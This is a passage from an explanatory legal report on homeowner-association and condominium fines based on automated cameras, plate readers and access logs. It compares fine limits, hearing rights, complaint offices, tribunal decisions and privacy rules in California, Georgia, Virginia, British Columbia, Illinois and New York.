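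It's less clear whether she can see what the software produced. Popular AI could not confirm that residents are guaranteed the image, the score or the reasons for it. She can file a public records request, which the city says it will handle under its normal rules.

### California's $100 cap and right to cure

California has gone further than most states in limiting association fines. *AB-130 Housing* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect on June 30, 2025, caps fines at $100 per violation or the amount in the association's own schedule of fines, whichever is lower. It also bars associations from adding late charges or interest.

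The cap has an exception for violations that may harm health or safety in the common area or on another member's property. Before imposing a larger fine, the board has to explain the harm in a written finding at an open meeting. In a region prone to wildfires, a board could plausibly make such a finding about dry brush, but one about a trash can would be harder to justify. A language model could draft a finding in seconds for every violation the system flags, but the directors would still have to adopt each one at a meeting their neighbors can attend.

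Before fining a member, the board must give at least 10 days' written notice of a meeting, describe the alleged violation and let the member speak. It can't impose a fine if the member fixes the problem before the meeting. If the repair would take longer, a financial commitment to it is enough, such as a signed contract with a painter. The board must send its decision within 14 days, and a fine has no effect if the board skipped any of these steps.

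As in Florida, software could take the picture and send the notice, but people would have to meet before anyone owed money. The right to cure would eliminate most fines for short-lived breaches, because someone who leaves a trash can out on Tuesday and puts it away on Wednesday has fixed the problem before any meeting. California's right to cure omits the qualifier "if applicable" that appears in Florida's statute.

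The right to cure doesn't help an owner whom the software flagged by mistake. An owner with tall grass can mow it and owe nothing, but one whose grass was never too tall has nothing to fix. She has to go to the meeting, or at least send a photograph, and persuade the board that the software was wrong. If 19 such owners get a notice every week, the law requires all 19 to do more than the neighbors who broke the rules.

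The cap also depends on what counts as a new violation, which the two sections on fines don't define. Suppose an owner paints her fence the wrong shade of brown and leaves it that way for a year.

| How the association counts | Fines in a year |
|---|---|
| One violation for as long as the fence stays brown | $100 |
| A new violation for each monthly board meeting | $1,200 |
| A new violation for each weekly scan | $5,200 |
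| A new violation for each daily scan | $36,500 |

The fence is the same in every row, so it would be strange if an association could multiply the fine by driving past more often. An owner could also point out that the statute requires penalties to be "reasonable." The association could fairly reply that if it could fine her only once, she could keep the fence for $100, and it would have to sue to get the fence repainted. Counting by the month seems a reasonable compromise, though the statute doesn't require it. Florida's statute at least has a separate limit for continuing violations.

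Counting violations by the scan would also cause practical problems for the board, because a weekly scan would flag the fence again before the 10 days' notice for the first flag had run out. The board would have to send a new notice for each flag or group several flags into one notice, and a mistake in any notice would make the fine based on it ineffective.

| Check | Flagged owner in a California association | Flagged owner in Dallas |
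|---|---|---|
| Reason | The notice must describe the alleged violation | The citation must state the charge |
| Evidence | The notice need not include the photograph | No clear guarantee of the image or score, but she can request public records and the inspector's presence |
| Human decision | The board must meet before it imposes a fine | Staff review each flag before the city acts on it |
| Independent review | A court | A hearing officer, then the municipal court |
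| Remedy | A fine has no effect if the board skipped a required step | The court can find her not liable, but she needs a bond to delay payment |

### How far judges defer to boards

When an owner sues over a fine, the judge may defer to the board. In *Nahrstedt v. Lakeside Village Condominium Association* (1994), a California Supreme Court case, Natore Nahrstedt kept three cats in a 530-unit complex whose recorded covenants banned them. The association fined her for each month they stayed. She argued that her cats never went outside and bothered nobody. The court held that judges should enforce a recorded restriction unless it is arbitrary, violates public policy or does far more harm than good to the development as a whole, even if it makes little sense for a particular owner.

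In *Lamden v. La Jolla Shores Clubdominium Homeowners Association* (1999), a board treated termites spot by spot instead of fumigating the building. The court deferred to the board's choice, reasoning that directors know their building better than a judge does. It required directors to act in good faith, within their powers and after a reasonable investigation.

Neither decision gives a board much support when it acts on a mistaken flag. *Nahrstedt* protects the rule against trash cans in front yards, but it doesn't establish that a particular owner broke it. *Lamden* was about maintenance, and courts might not extend it to fines. If they did, its requirement of a reasonable investigation would become important. A board that mailed out every notice the software produced would not have investigated the violations, though it could reply that it had investigated the software and chosen a good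 product. That reply would be reasonable if the board had tested the product on its own streets and checked a sample of the flags each month, but weak if it knew that 29 percent of the flags were wrong and sent the letters anyway.

Legal scholars have also questioned whether boards deserve this much deference. Pollack (2013), in *Judicial Deference and Institutional Character*, argues that courts should defer less to institutions that are less accountable. State courts most often treat associations like business corporations, which Pollack considers a mistake because the leaders of the two are accountable in very different ways. For example, a dissatisfied shareholder can quickly sell her shares, but a homeowner has to move. Pollack proposes that courts review associations more as they review administrative agencies.

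Courts generally judge an agency's decision by the evidence it had and the reasons it gave at the time, and the same approach would suit automated fines. A board would have to produce the photograph and explain how it showed a breach, and couldn't simply answer that the software had flagged the house. Volunteers would have to write reasons for every fine, and some would make mistakes that a lawyer could exploit, but a board probably shouldn't impose a fine it can't explain in two sentences.

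### Selective enforcement when every house is on record

The best argument for automated inspection is that it treats everyone alike. A manager who drives through once a month may go easy on the board president's house, and a system that relies on complaints lets feuding neighbors use the rules against each other. A camera that photographs every house each week avoids both problems. Its dated photos can also help an owner show that a trailer she was cited for was in her neighbor's driveway.

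Consistency would also help associations in court. Owners often claim selective enforcement, but that defense will usually fail if the association can show that it scanned every house and sent a letter for every breach.

An owner's argument that the association has waived a covenant becomes stronger if the association scans every home and acts on only some of the breaches it finds. Iowa State University Extension's *Concrete wall 9 feet high, 800 feet long*, an account of a dispute over a wall, explains that the owner generally has to show that the association knew of earlier breaches and acted inconsistently with the rule. A board that relied on an occasional drive could often say that it hadn't noticed them, but a board that scans weekly has a list. If it received 47 correct flags for visible trash cans and pursued 10 of them, its own records would show 37 breaches that it knew about and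 tolerated.

The first scan could make a rule unenforceable by showing how many owners break it. In *Hood v. Straatmeyer* (2025), South Dakota's Supreme Court refused to enforce covenants where neighbors had tolerated widespread violations of the same covenant and making everyone comply would have been impractical (Harvard Law School's *Condominiums and Homeowners Associations*). The covenants included a 40-foot setback between buildings and property lines. If an association's scan found that half of the sheds were too close to the boundary, owners could use the results as evidence for the same defense.

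Boards can reduce this risk by telling owners before the first scan that they will excuse existing violations and act only on new ones. In a 1985 case about enclosed balconies in a Miami condominium, a Florida appeals court let an association do this because it had told every owner about the policy. A board could also adopt a written threshold, such as acting only on grass taller than 12 inches, and apply it to everyone. A judge would probably accept that as a reason for ignoring most flags, but a manager who picked 10 names from the list would have a harder time justifying the choice.

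An owner who claims selective enforcement has to prove that the board treated them differently. In Arizona, where owners can take some disputes to a state office, one owner claimed that an association had selectively enforced its term limits to keep the owner off the 2024 ballot. The owner did not meet the burden of proof and did not get the $500 filing fee back, according to AZ HOA Watch's *Tatum Highlands Community Association, INC. vs Matthew P. Petrovic*. The case did not involve cameras, but an owner fined for a trash can would carry the same burden.

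Scan records would be ideal evidence for an owner who claims selective enforcement, because they would list every other house with a visible trash can and what the board did about it. But the association would hold those records, and California lets associations withhold records of other members' discipline, so an owner there would probably have to sue to learn whether she had a defense.

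## Georgia's 2026 law and other state complaint offices for owners

From January 1, 2027, anyone who lives under an association in Georgia can complain to the Secretary of State, which is cheaper than suing. The Secretary of State appoints a hearing officer, and the association must stop collecting the disputed fine in the meantime. Several other states have offices that take owners' complaints, but most can only give advice.

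### Registration and how to avoid it

The *Georgia Property Owners' Bill of Rights Act* (SB 406) requires associations to register each year with the Secretary of State. An association must pay $100 and submit its governing documents, its officers' names and a financial statement no more than a year old. Until it registers, it can't collect fines or fees, record a lien or start a foreclosure. The House passed the bill 155–10, according to WSB-TV, and Governor Brian Kemp signed it on May 12, 2026.

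An association can register without showing that it fines people fairly. It may operate as soon as it files, and the Act doesn't require the form to cover cameras or hearings. The Secretary of State can later suspend the registration, limit the association's fines or bar a director, but only on listed grounds, such as a misleading filing, an unpaid fee or a willful violation of the Act or its rules. Carelessly issuing wrong fines is not a listed ground, though the Secretary of State could perhaps add it by making a rule against it.

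An association can also opt out in writing, but it then can't fine anyone. Stroud and Harris (2026), in *Georgia Community Associations Face Major Regulatory Changes Under SB 406*, conclude that it also gives up liens and foreclosure. The Act is less clear, because its ban on liens applies to an "owners' association," a term it defines to exclude associations that have opted out. The rule for associations that have opted out mentions only fines, fees and demands for future dues in advance.

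The same definition may exclude them from the complaint process, which covers harm done by an "owners' association." An association that punishes people by towing their cars or switching off their gate badges might therefore opt out, lose few of the powers it uses, and never face a hearing officer.

### What changed in July and what changes in January

Only the section on legal fees took effect on July 1, 2026. Before an association can charge an owner for its legal fees, it must send her a certified or overnight letter that identifies the unpaid fines, give her 30 days to pay, and itemize the lawyer's charges. In a trial without a jury, the judge must decide whether the charges are reasonable. The section makes an exception for emergencies.

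The rest takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Act applies the earlier July date only to legal fees, and ACCG, which represents Georgia's counties, reads it the same way. But the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia Property Owners' Associations Division FAQ* gives July as the date for the foreclosure changes too, and Kiplinger's *Georgia Is Cracking Down on HOAs. Could Your State Be Next?* (2026) does the same, though less precisely.

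From January, an association under the state's Property Owners' Association Act must wait 60 days after a warning letter before it forecloses, up from 30. The owner must also owe at least a year's regular dues, though this threshold can't be lower than $2,000 or higher than $4,000. An owner who pays $100 a month would have to owe $2,000, and one who pays $500 a month would have to owe $4,000. Fines no longer count toward the total, so an association can't reach it with camera tickets. These limits don't apply to condominiums, according to Stroud and Harris.

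None of these letters has to arrive before the fine. Florida and California require people to meet before an owner owes anything, but Georgia's new law doesn't require a hearing or even that a person look at the photograph. A Georgia owner's right to speak before being fined still depends mainly on her association's documents.

### One $100 fine from complaint to appeal

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an association's software misreads a license plate and bills an owner $100 for speeding on a day when her car was in a repair shop.

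| Step | Time limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written complaint to the Secretary of State | 180 days, so by August 28 | The Act sets no filing fee |
| Investigation, and a hearing if the officer orders one | None | The loser of a hearing pays the state $100 |
| Compliance with the officer's conclusions | 15 days | None |
| Appeal to a court | 20 days | Filing costs and the hearing transcript, and the loser pays the winner's court costs |

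The officer has to investigate but can choose whether to hold a hearing. If an owner pays a $100 fine without complaining, it costs her $100. If she complains and loses at a hearing, she owes the fine and the $100 fee. Ignoring her time, complaining is worthwhile if she has a better than even chance of winning. The flat fee discourages complaints about small fines the most. She would need an 80 percent chance of winning to justify contesting a $25 fine, but only a 20 percent chance for a $400 fine.

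If the owner wins and the association ignores the result, she or the officer can go to court to enforce the claim. The officer's conclusions therefore carry more weight than advice but less than a court judgment. The Act's opening summary refers to "binding arbitration," but none of its sections provides for it.

Either side can appeal. According to the Secretary of State's FAQ, appeals over claims below $15,000 go to magistrate court and larger ones go to superior court. SB 406 ties that threshold to the magistrate court's limit, which the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 999* (2026) raises to $25,000 for cases filed from January 1, 2027. A $100 fine would go to magistrate court under either limit. The filing deposit there is at most $22, before the cost of serving papers and other charges, but the transcript could easily cost more than the fine.

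The court considers the case afresh and, according to Brim and Boy's *Georgia's Senate Bill 406* (2026), owes no deference to the hearing officer. It might still defer to the board on matters such as whether a 25 mph limit is sensible, but that deference wouldn't help an association show that the car was there.

### Why it matters that collection stops

Georgia sets no deadline for its hearing officers, and Virginia's Common Interest Community Ombudsman took almost 14 months to decide one complaint it received in May 2025. Suppose an association's billing software adds $25 a month to any unpaid fine and mails a reminder each time until someone stops it. Nobody on the board has to decide to pressure the owner. Over 14 months, the software would add $350 in late charges to a $100 fine, and many people would pay a fine they didn't owe to avoid that.

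In Georgia, filing a complaint automatically bars the association from "collecting or attempting to collect" the disputed fine. The ban also covers fines related to the subject of the complaint, so if the software flags the same approved door color every week, one complaint should cover all the fines. Associations will need a way to put an account on hold, since a reminder the software sends on its own is still an attempt to collect.

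The Act has no provision on whether late charges can keep building up during the pause. If they can, an owner who loses after 14 months would owe $550, made up of the fine, the state's fee and the late charges. She would then need about an 82 percent chance of winning, rather than 50 percent, to make complaining worthwhile. The Secretary of State could prevent this with a rule that freezes the balance on the day she complains.

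The pause also ends too early. It expires when the officer gives conclusions after a hearing, though the officer can extend it by 15 days. The owner has 20 days to appeal, so the association can start collecting again before her time to appeal runs out and continue throughout the appeal. But if the officer decides that no hearing is necessary, the Act doesn't say when the pause ends, and under a literal reading it would never end.

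Legislators added the pause late, after a House committee's draft from March 2026, published by the Georgia General Assembly, had left it out. The draft would instead have suspended the state's orders during an appeal and let an owner delay a foreclosure by up to 90 days. The final version helps more people with small fines, because few of them will appeal.

A less noticed rule requires associations, from January, to apply payments to regular dues first and to fines near the end. This may help even owners who never complain. Suppose an owner pays her $300 quarterly dues but refuses to pay a $100 fine. If the software applies her payment to the fine first, she is $100 behind on her dues and may owe a late charge on those too. According to Brim and Boy, the new rule reverses the order in most governing documents and accounting systems, so associations that don't change their software in time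 will break the law automatically.

### Evidence from a machine

SB 406 doesn't mention cameras, automated detection, AI or the accuracy of evidence. Georgia's legislators did regulate AI in health insurance in the same session, when they passed SB 444. That law lets health insurers automate tasks with AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). But insurers may not base a coverage decision solely on AI, and a licensed health care provider has to approve any denial, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

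Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, who sponsored the insurance law, told WGAU that if an insurer is going to deny treatment, "there has to be a human in the process." BillTrack50 also lists her as a sponsor of SB 406. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. A denied operation is far more serious than a speeding fine, so it makes sense to demand more of insurers. Still, having one director look at each photograph would have been a very small burden for associations.

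Without a special rule, a hearing officer has to treat a camera's output like any other disputed fact. The owner whose car was in the shop can show a receipt and will probably win. An owner who was driving, but at 25 rather than 34, has a harder case because she needs the camera's calibration records, which the vendor may hold. The Act lets officials subpoena documents in hearings about an association's registration, but the section on owners' complaints doesn't repeat that power. That section also doesn't specify whether the association has to prove the camera right or the owner has to prove it wrong.

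The Act helps preserve evidence. Associations must keep all records relating to a fine, including electronic ones, for at least 10 years, and state officials may examine them. This matters for license plate readers because Flock deletes its data after 30 days, while an owner has 180 days to complain. An association that fines someone based on a plate image would probably have to save a copy.

It is unclear whether the owner can get that copy herself. She has a right to association records "in compliance with" state law and the governing documents. Stroud and Harris ask what happens if the governing documents deny access to financial records, and the same problem could arise with photographs.

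The Secretary of State's office expected to release draft rules for public comment in October 2026. Rules could require a photograph with every automated fine and specify who has the burden of proof. The office is already accepting complaints but won't act on them before January 1.

### Advice in Virginia, and a court that Florida didn't create

Virginia created its ombudsman in 2008. An owner must first use her association's own complaint procedure. If she loses, she has 30 days to notify the ombudsman, according to the statute on FindLaw. She pays $25 unless she qualifies for a waiver, as Whiteford's *Changes to the Virginia Ombudsman Complaint Regulations* explains. The ombudsman then determines whether the association's decision may conflict with state law. In *Office of the Common Interest Community Ombudsman Determinations*, the office calls this determination "legally non-binding,"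 and nobody can appeal it.

Since August 2025, Virginia's complaint rules have covered only violations of statutes, not of an association's own documents, as the law firm Rees Broome (2025) explains. The owner whose plate was misread could complain that the board fined her without a hearing, because Virginia law regulates hearings. If she had a hearing and the board wrongly accepted the camera's misreading, the ombudsman would probably have nothing to review.

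Virginia's Common Interest Community Ombudsman issued 44 determinations in the year to June 2026, and its next list has 30 more from July 6 to August 18. These figures count decisions rather than complaints, so the number of unhappy owners is probably higher. In its *Office of the Common Interest Community Ombudsman Annual Report*, the office described an "unusually high number of complaints" in the year to October 2025.

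Response times vary a lot. The ombudsman decided a complaint about Hunington Ridge III Condominium 16 days after receiving it, but the association had taken more than five months to answer the owner. At Barcroft Mews, the association took about six weeks and the ombudsman about five months. The office also found that many associations' final decisions leave out details the regulations require, such as the date or the rule that supports the decision, and owners can't argue well against a decision without knowing which rule it relies on.

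One determination from March 24, 2026, concerned the Collington Community Association. The ombudsman lists its topics as the adoption and enforcement of rules and the use of electronic badges to enter common areas. Complaint systems built around fines are poorly suited to disputes over badges. If an association switches off a resident's pool badge, she owes no money, so a pause on collection like Georgia's would not help her. None of the other 73 topic descriptions mentions cameras, AI or the accuracy of evidence, though one concerns the use of technology to give notice.

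Utah and Minnesota have newer offices. Utah's can issue advisory opinions and Minnesota's can try to mediate, but neither can order an association to cancel a fine. An ombudsman may still settle many disputes, because a volunteer board will often back down when a state official tells it that it broke the law. Advice is less useful when the board believes its camera correctly detected a violation.

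Florida's failed HB 657 would have let local courts set up programs for these disputes. A judge's ruling would have bound the association, as some Canadian tribunals' orders do. But each case would still have been a lawsuit, and the owner would probably have faced the usual risk of having to pay the association's lawyer.

| Check | Owner in Georgia from 2027 | Owner in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The Act doesn't say what a notice of a fine must contain | The final decision on her complaint must cite the rule, but many don't |
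| Evidence | Access to association records, perhaps limited by the governing documents | Access to books and records, with exceptions |
| Human decision | The Act requires none before the fine | State law gives her notice and a chance to be heard |
| Independent review | A hearing officer, then a court | The ombudsman, on questions of state law, or a court |
| Remedy | Collection stops, and she can sue to enforce a favorable result | The association may ignore the ombudsman |

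### The industry's objections

The Community Associations Institute's *2026 Georgia End of Session Report* (2026) calls SB 406 "a huge legislative overreach." The trade group argues that Georgia has always treated associations as private bodies based on contract, and that the Act overrides agreements owners made long ago. It expects higher costs, more lawsuits and fewer people willing to serve on boards. Its members sent legislators more than 16,000 emails against the bill, and the group asked the governor to veto it.

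The $100 annual registration fee is trivial. By the institute's count, Georgia has 889,000 homes in 11,400 associations, an average of 78 each, so the fee comes to about $1.28 a home. Records, hearings and lawyers will cost more. The institute also has a point about duplication, since associations already register with the Secretary of State as corporations. The state replies that the older filing only creates the business entity, but it could surely have put both on one form.

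The institute's strongest argument is that foreclosure is the only serious tool against owners who don't pay their dues, and that their neighbors have to make up the difference. An owner who pays $100 a month can now miss 20 payments before the association can foreclose. But the association can still sue her for the money, and the Act extends liens for unpaid dues from four years to six. The argument also has little to do with fines, because a community doesn't need income from speeding tickets to cover expenses such as clubhouse insurance.

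According to Kiplinger, owners told legislators for years that they had little recourse in disputes over fines and collections and could face foreclosure over fairly small debts. The institute persuaded legislators to remove a complaints board from SB 406, arguing that the board would have had little power to solve disputes. It offered owners no state alternative, and it counts the defeat of a separate bill for an ombudsman as a success. Its position is consistent with the belief that associations should govern themselves, but it leaves an owner wrongly fined $100 with as little recourse as before.

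The state may struggle with the workload. If the owners of one home in 100 filed a complaint each year, hearing officers would have about 8,900 to investigate. Registration fees would bring in at most $1.14 million. If the state spent all of it on these complaints, it would have at most $128 for each.

Boards would have to answer the complaints too, which gives those that use automated inspection another reason to check flags before they fine anyone.

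## Condominium access records, face recognition and Canadian tribunals

An owner who wins before a Georgia hearing officer may still have to go to court if the association ignores the result. In British Columbia, an owner can take a condominium fine to an online tribunal whose orders courts enforce like their own judgments. The tribunal publishes its reasons, so its decisions show how much weight it gives door logs and camera footage when someone contests them.

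### What a shared building records

A condominium's residents all pass through the same few doors, so door records can show their movements without a camera in anyone's home. A key fob contains a chip with a number. When a resident holds the fob to a reader, the system checks whether that number may open the door, then stores the number, the door and the time. The building also keeps a list of who has which fob, so every entry can be linked to a household. *Vancouver Strata Access Control Privacy Rules*, a guide from ButterflyMX, which sells access systems, describes other records a building may hold, covering phone-based keys, visitor lists and intercom calls. The guide is good evidence of what the equipment can store, but not of what boards do with the data.

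A fob log shows which fob opened a door, but not who was holding it or who walked in behind. An elevator camera can record some of what the log misses, such as a guest with a suitcase, or a dog in a building that bans dogs. A parking sensor detects only that a car is in the stall, so the board needs a person or a plate reader to find out whose car it is.

Face recognition lets residents enter without fobs. Software turns the image of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists stored for enrolled residents, and opens the door if it is close enough to one of them. False matches become more likely as more people enroll. If the software confuses two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, a visitor compared with 400 residents has about a 4 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^400) of matching at least one. The system would then let the visitor in and record the entry as a resident's.

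*Order P21-06* (Siew, 2021), a ruling by an adjudicator for British Columbia's privacy commissioner, gives one of the fullest accounts of a building's practices. It concerns the Icon towers in downtown Vancouver, which have 176 units, cameras in about 28 places and fob readers in about 30. A screen at the concierge's desk showed each use of a fob as it happened, with the registered holder, time and place. The board used footage to investigate aggressive dogs, junk in the garbage rooms and a heater on a resident's balcony. In 2020 it used the fob database to cut off elevator access for units hosting short-term guests, but it stopped after a couple of weeks because it decided this was unsafe.

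Boards also use fob records to look for short-term rentals, since new groups of strangers every few days suggest Airbnb guests. BC OIPC's *Order P25-01* describes an organization that could use fob and video records to check whether someone lived at an address. None of the tribunal decisions described below involved face recognition or parking sensors.

### Section 135 and the limits on fines

British Columbia calls a condominium association a strata corporation and its board a council. The province's *Strata Property Act* (1998) lets the council fine an owner or tenant, charge them for fixing the problem, or bar them from a recreational facility for a reasonable time. Under section 135, the council must first receive a complaint, give the person details of the complaint in writing, and give them a reasonable opportunity to answer, including a hearing if they ask for one.

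Section 135 therefore protects people whose pool fobs the council wants to switch off, as well as people facing fines. An elevator isn't a recreational facility, so the Act's list of penalties doesn't cover what the Icon council did in 2020.

The Act also includes standard bylaws, which apply unless a strata corporation files different ones. They bar the council from delegating the decision on whether someone broke a rule and should be fined. A council under those bylaws could use software to find the breach and draft the letter, but its members would have to decide the case themselves.

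Each strata corporation sets its own fines, up to provincial maximums of C$50 for breaking a rule, C$200 for breaking most bylaws and C$1,000 a day for breaking a bylaw against short-term accommodation. Once the council has followed the procedure in section 135, it can keep fining for a continuing breach without repeating that procedure. A C$200 fine every seven days comes to C$10,400 in a year, and C$1,000 a day comes to C$365,000.

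The Act bars liens for fines, but an unpaid fine can still delay a sale. A seller needs a certificate that she owes the strata corporation nothing, and the strata corporation can count fines as money owed. An owner who has started a tribunal case can still get the certificate by paying the disputed amount to the strata corporation to hold in trust.

### How fines fared at the tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal has heard strata disputes since 2016. A single member usually decides from written submissions, based on which side's account is more likely. The member may accept evidence that a court would not. In the cases below, the tribunal's fees came to $225, which the loser normally pays.

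Thuan La's strata corporation fined him, mainly for short-term rentals at his apartment on the 46th floor. It then wrongly told his bank that the debt could become a lien, and the bank paid. In *La v. The Owners, Strata Plan EPS4743* (2022), Goodwin found that stills from the lobby and elevator cameras showed people riding to the 46th floor with suitcases, but none showed anyone entering or leaving La's apartment. The footage was not sufficient proof, so La recovered $9,400. A hallway camera might have settled the matter, but it would also have recorded every visitor to his neighbors.

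In *Choi v. The Owners, Strata Plan EPS4044* (Gibson, 2020), the strata corporation won $14,450. It had photographs, which the owners didn't dispute, of groups of strangers in the elevator and sometimes entering the apartment. One owner had also admitted to short-term rentals in writing, and several guests had told the building manager how they came to be there. The tribunal still canceled one $1,000 fine because the strata corporation had based it on an advertisement for a three-bedroom unit, and the owners' apartment had only one bedroom.

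Good records don't help a board that enforces the wrong rule or fines the wrong person. In *The Owners, Strata Plan EPS3583 v. Kondra* (Cambrey, 2023), a concierge checked fob and video records after residents complained, and concluded that different groups had stayed in a unit over about a month. The strata corporation claimed $30,000 and got nothing. Its bylaw prohibited only renting, which courts have held doesn't include Airbnb-style stays. A court had also given the owner's former spouse sole use of the unit at the time.

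Other strata corporations lost because they skipped a step. British Columbia's Court of Appeal canceled an owner's fines for this reason in the 2016 *Terry* case (Zakreski, 2016), and the tribunal has applied section 135 strictly since. In *The Owners, Strata Plan EPS7717 v. Bains* (Cambrey, 2025), the owners had advertised on Airbnb and had asked for a hearing. The council scheduled it for March 16, 2023, but before then it charged them $1,000 a day for 29 days. The tribunal canceled the $29,000 and upheld a single $200 fine for the advertisement. In another case, it cut $39,000 in daily fines to $1,000 because the strata corporation had received one complaint and sent one notice, iNFOnews reported. The tribunal also rejected a charge for repairs to a parkade gate, which a strata corporation blamed on misuse of a fob, for lack of notice, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Tribunal dismisses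 small claim from strata corporation in damaged parkade gate incident*.

Aliyah Lalani's case shows why a condominium council must provide details of an alleged violation before imposing a fine. On February 9, 2024, her building's manager emailed her a letter dated two weeks earlier. It alleged that a family had stayed in her unit from December 14 to January 2 and mentioned a fine of up to $200. She asked for details, but before she got them, the council fined her $1,000 a day for 19 days. According to Lalani, the concierge's report, which arrived five days after the fine, said the family moved in on December 23. She therefore could not have pointed out the nine-day difference, which amounted to $9,000, before she was fined.

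The tribunal ordered a refund of the $19,000 in *Lalani v. The Owners, Strata Plan LMS 2472* (Nyhuus, 2026). Lalani had paid because she was selling the unit. The tribunal found that the guest's agreement ran for 31 days, which the bylaw allowed, even if the family stayed for fewer. It also held that the council should have proceeded against Lalani's tenant, a company that hosted the guests, and should have sent the details before imposing the fine. The case dates from 2024 and the decision came in March 2026, so Lalani was without the money for about two years.

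### What the privacy commissioner allows

The tribunal decides whether a fine stands, while the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC) is mainly responsible for deciding whether the building should have been recording at all, under the province's Personal Information Protection Act. The Act covers visitors and tenants as well as owners, and it allows an organization to collect personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

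The owners at the Icon towers had voted for a bylaw authorizing the cameras and fob records. Siew held that the bylaw removed the need for each person's consent for most of its purposes, and that it applied even to visitors. But consent could not make an inappropriate purpose appropriate. This limits the argument that owners who accept an association's rules have also accepted how it enforces them.

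The council told Siew that there had been "numerous" break-ins, but it supplied no incident reports. She contrasted this with an Alberta gym that had recorded about 900 locker room thefts in three years, and only 10 in the two years after it installed cameras. She let the council keep a list of who held each fob and keep using cameras against illegal dumping in the garbage rooms and damage in the parkade. The council had to stop recording where people used their fobs and stop using the cameras for anything else. Her order left it free to try again with better evidence.

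Siew's ruling was stricter about fobs than an earlier guide from a civil liberties group, BCCLA's *Privacy Strata Corporations* (2019), which accepted fob tracking if the building had a policy of destroying the records. Her ruling on cameras also differed from *Order P09-02* (Fedorak, 2009), which allowed them at another building's exterior doors and in its parkade to prevent unauthorized entry and theft, but not to enforce bylaws. Residents in that case had complained that their building used footage to catch people who broke the dress code or let their dogs walk in instead of carrying them. Siew rejected cameras against break-ins and theft for lack of evidence, but accepted them for enforcing the garbage bylaws.

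Alberta has a similar statute. In Alberta OIPC's *Order PIPA2025-03* (2025), a condominium corporation with cameras in its common areas made no submission, and the adjudicator ordered it to stop the surveillance. The tribunal in British Columbia can be more lenient. It let one strata corporation keep its cameras but ordered it to write a privacy policy, according to Tri-City News' *Coquitlam strata told privacy policy required for video surveillance*.

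### Whether a machine can complain

Section 135 requires a complaint, but the Act doesn't define the word. Suppose software flags a unit because its fob has opened the lobby door on four Fridays in a row, each time as a camera recorded people with suitcases. None of the decisions above settles whether that flag counts as a complaint.

The wording points slightly against treating a message from the strata corporation's own equipment as a complaint, because the corporation must have "received" the complaint, which suggests that someone else sent it. The requirement also ensures that the conduct bothered at least one person enough to report it. But the tribunal hasn't been strict about where complaints come from. In the Bains case, the council president had phoned the number on the Airbnb listing, and the tribunal still accepted the notice that followed.

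A council could probably avoid the problem by having one of its members check each flag and sign a complaint. A person would then have looked at the evidence before the council contacted the owner, which Georgia's new law doesn't require.

Privacy law may be the bigger obstacle. Siew found it inappropriate to search live or recorded video for breaches that nobody had reported. In Kondra's building, the concierge checked the records only after residents complained, which is easier to justify. If a council searched its records before anyone complained, the commissioner could order it to stop. The tribunal might still uphold the fine, since it can accept evidence that a court would exclude.

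### Owners, tenants and Ontario's narrower tribunal

A tenant in British Columbia has the same right to particulars and a hearing as an owner, and either can apply to the tribunal. But the council must also tell the tenant's landlord about the complaint, and it can collect the fine from the tenant, the landlord or the owner. Tenants usually can't vote on the bylaws unless the landlord has passed on that right. The Act also allows tenants to be evicted for serious repeated breaches, while an owner who broke the same bylaw would normally face only fines and court orders.

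| Check | Fined owner in British Columbia | Fined tenant in British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Written particulars before the fine | The same |
| Evidence | Access to strata records, and a right to ask for footage of herself | A right to ask for footage of herself, but access to strata records only if the landlord has passed it on |
| Human decision | The council decides, after a hearing if she asks | The same, though she usually had no vote for the council |
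| Independent review | The Civil Resolution Tribunal | The same |
| Remedy | The tribunal can cancel the fine and order a refund | The same, but an eviction is a separate case |

The right to footage comes from privacy law, which treats an image of a person as personal information. In its guidance, the BC OIPC tells strata corporations to give out their privacy officer's contact details on request, so a tenant has someone to ask.

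Ontario's Condominium Authority Tribunal also works online, but it hears only certain kinds of dispute. It began with access to records in 2017, then added pets, vehicles, parking and storage in 2020 and nuisances such as noise and smoke in 2022. A dispute about Airbnb guests would usually go to mediation, arbitration or a court, unless the guests were also noisy or had parked in the wrong place.

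Ontario's tribunal is also less open to renters. Owners can bring cases, while tenants can generally only defend them. But Ontario's condominium statute gives boards no power to fine anyone. A board can try to recover what a breach cost it, but it can't use a fob log to impose a fine of $1,000 a day.

### Biometric and tenant data laws in Illinois and New York

No US state has a tribunal like British Columbia's for condominium fines, but some American laws regulate the records themselves.

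| | British Columbia | Illinois | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Anything about an identifiable person, including fob logs and video | Scans of faces, fingerprints and similar features | Data from keyless entry systems |
| Main duties | An appropriate purpose, notice, and consent or legal authority | Written notice, a signed release and a published deletion policy | Consent, a privacy notice, time limits on storage and a ban on selling data |
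| People protected | Owners, tenants and visitors | Anyone whose features are scanned | Tenants and their guests |
| Penalty | An order to stop, and damages only for actual harm | $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one | $200 to $1,000 for an unlawful sale of data |

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the most serious threat to a board that wants face recognition, because people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation, so a resident scanned four times a day could in theory have claimed $1.46 million for a year. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, but a building with 400 residents could still owe $400,000 at the lower rate of $1,000 each. Visitors are a particular problem because a camera that scans every face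 at the door will also scan a courier who hasn't signed a consent form. The act doesn't cover fob logs or ordinary video.

New York City's law is aimed at landlords. In 2019, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex in Brooklyn, got their landlord to drop a plan for face recognition at the entrances. Two years later, the city passed the Tenant Data Privacy Act, Local Law 63 of 2021 (New York Labor and Employment Law, *The New York City Tenant Data Privacy Act*, 2021). The act applies to apartment buildings with "smart access," which includes fobs and phone apps as well as biometric locks (Hunton Privacy Blog, *New York City Council Passes Tenant Data Privacy Act*, 2021). It also regulates the companies that install or run the systems (Hinshaw, *Privacy Law Essentials*, 2021).

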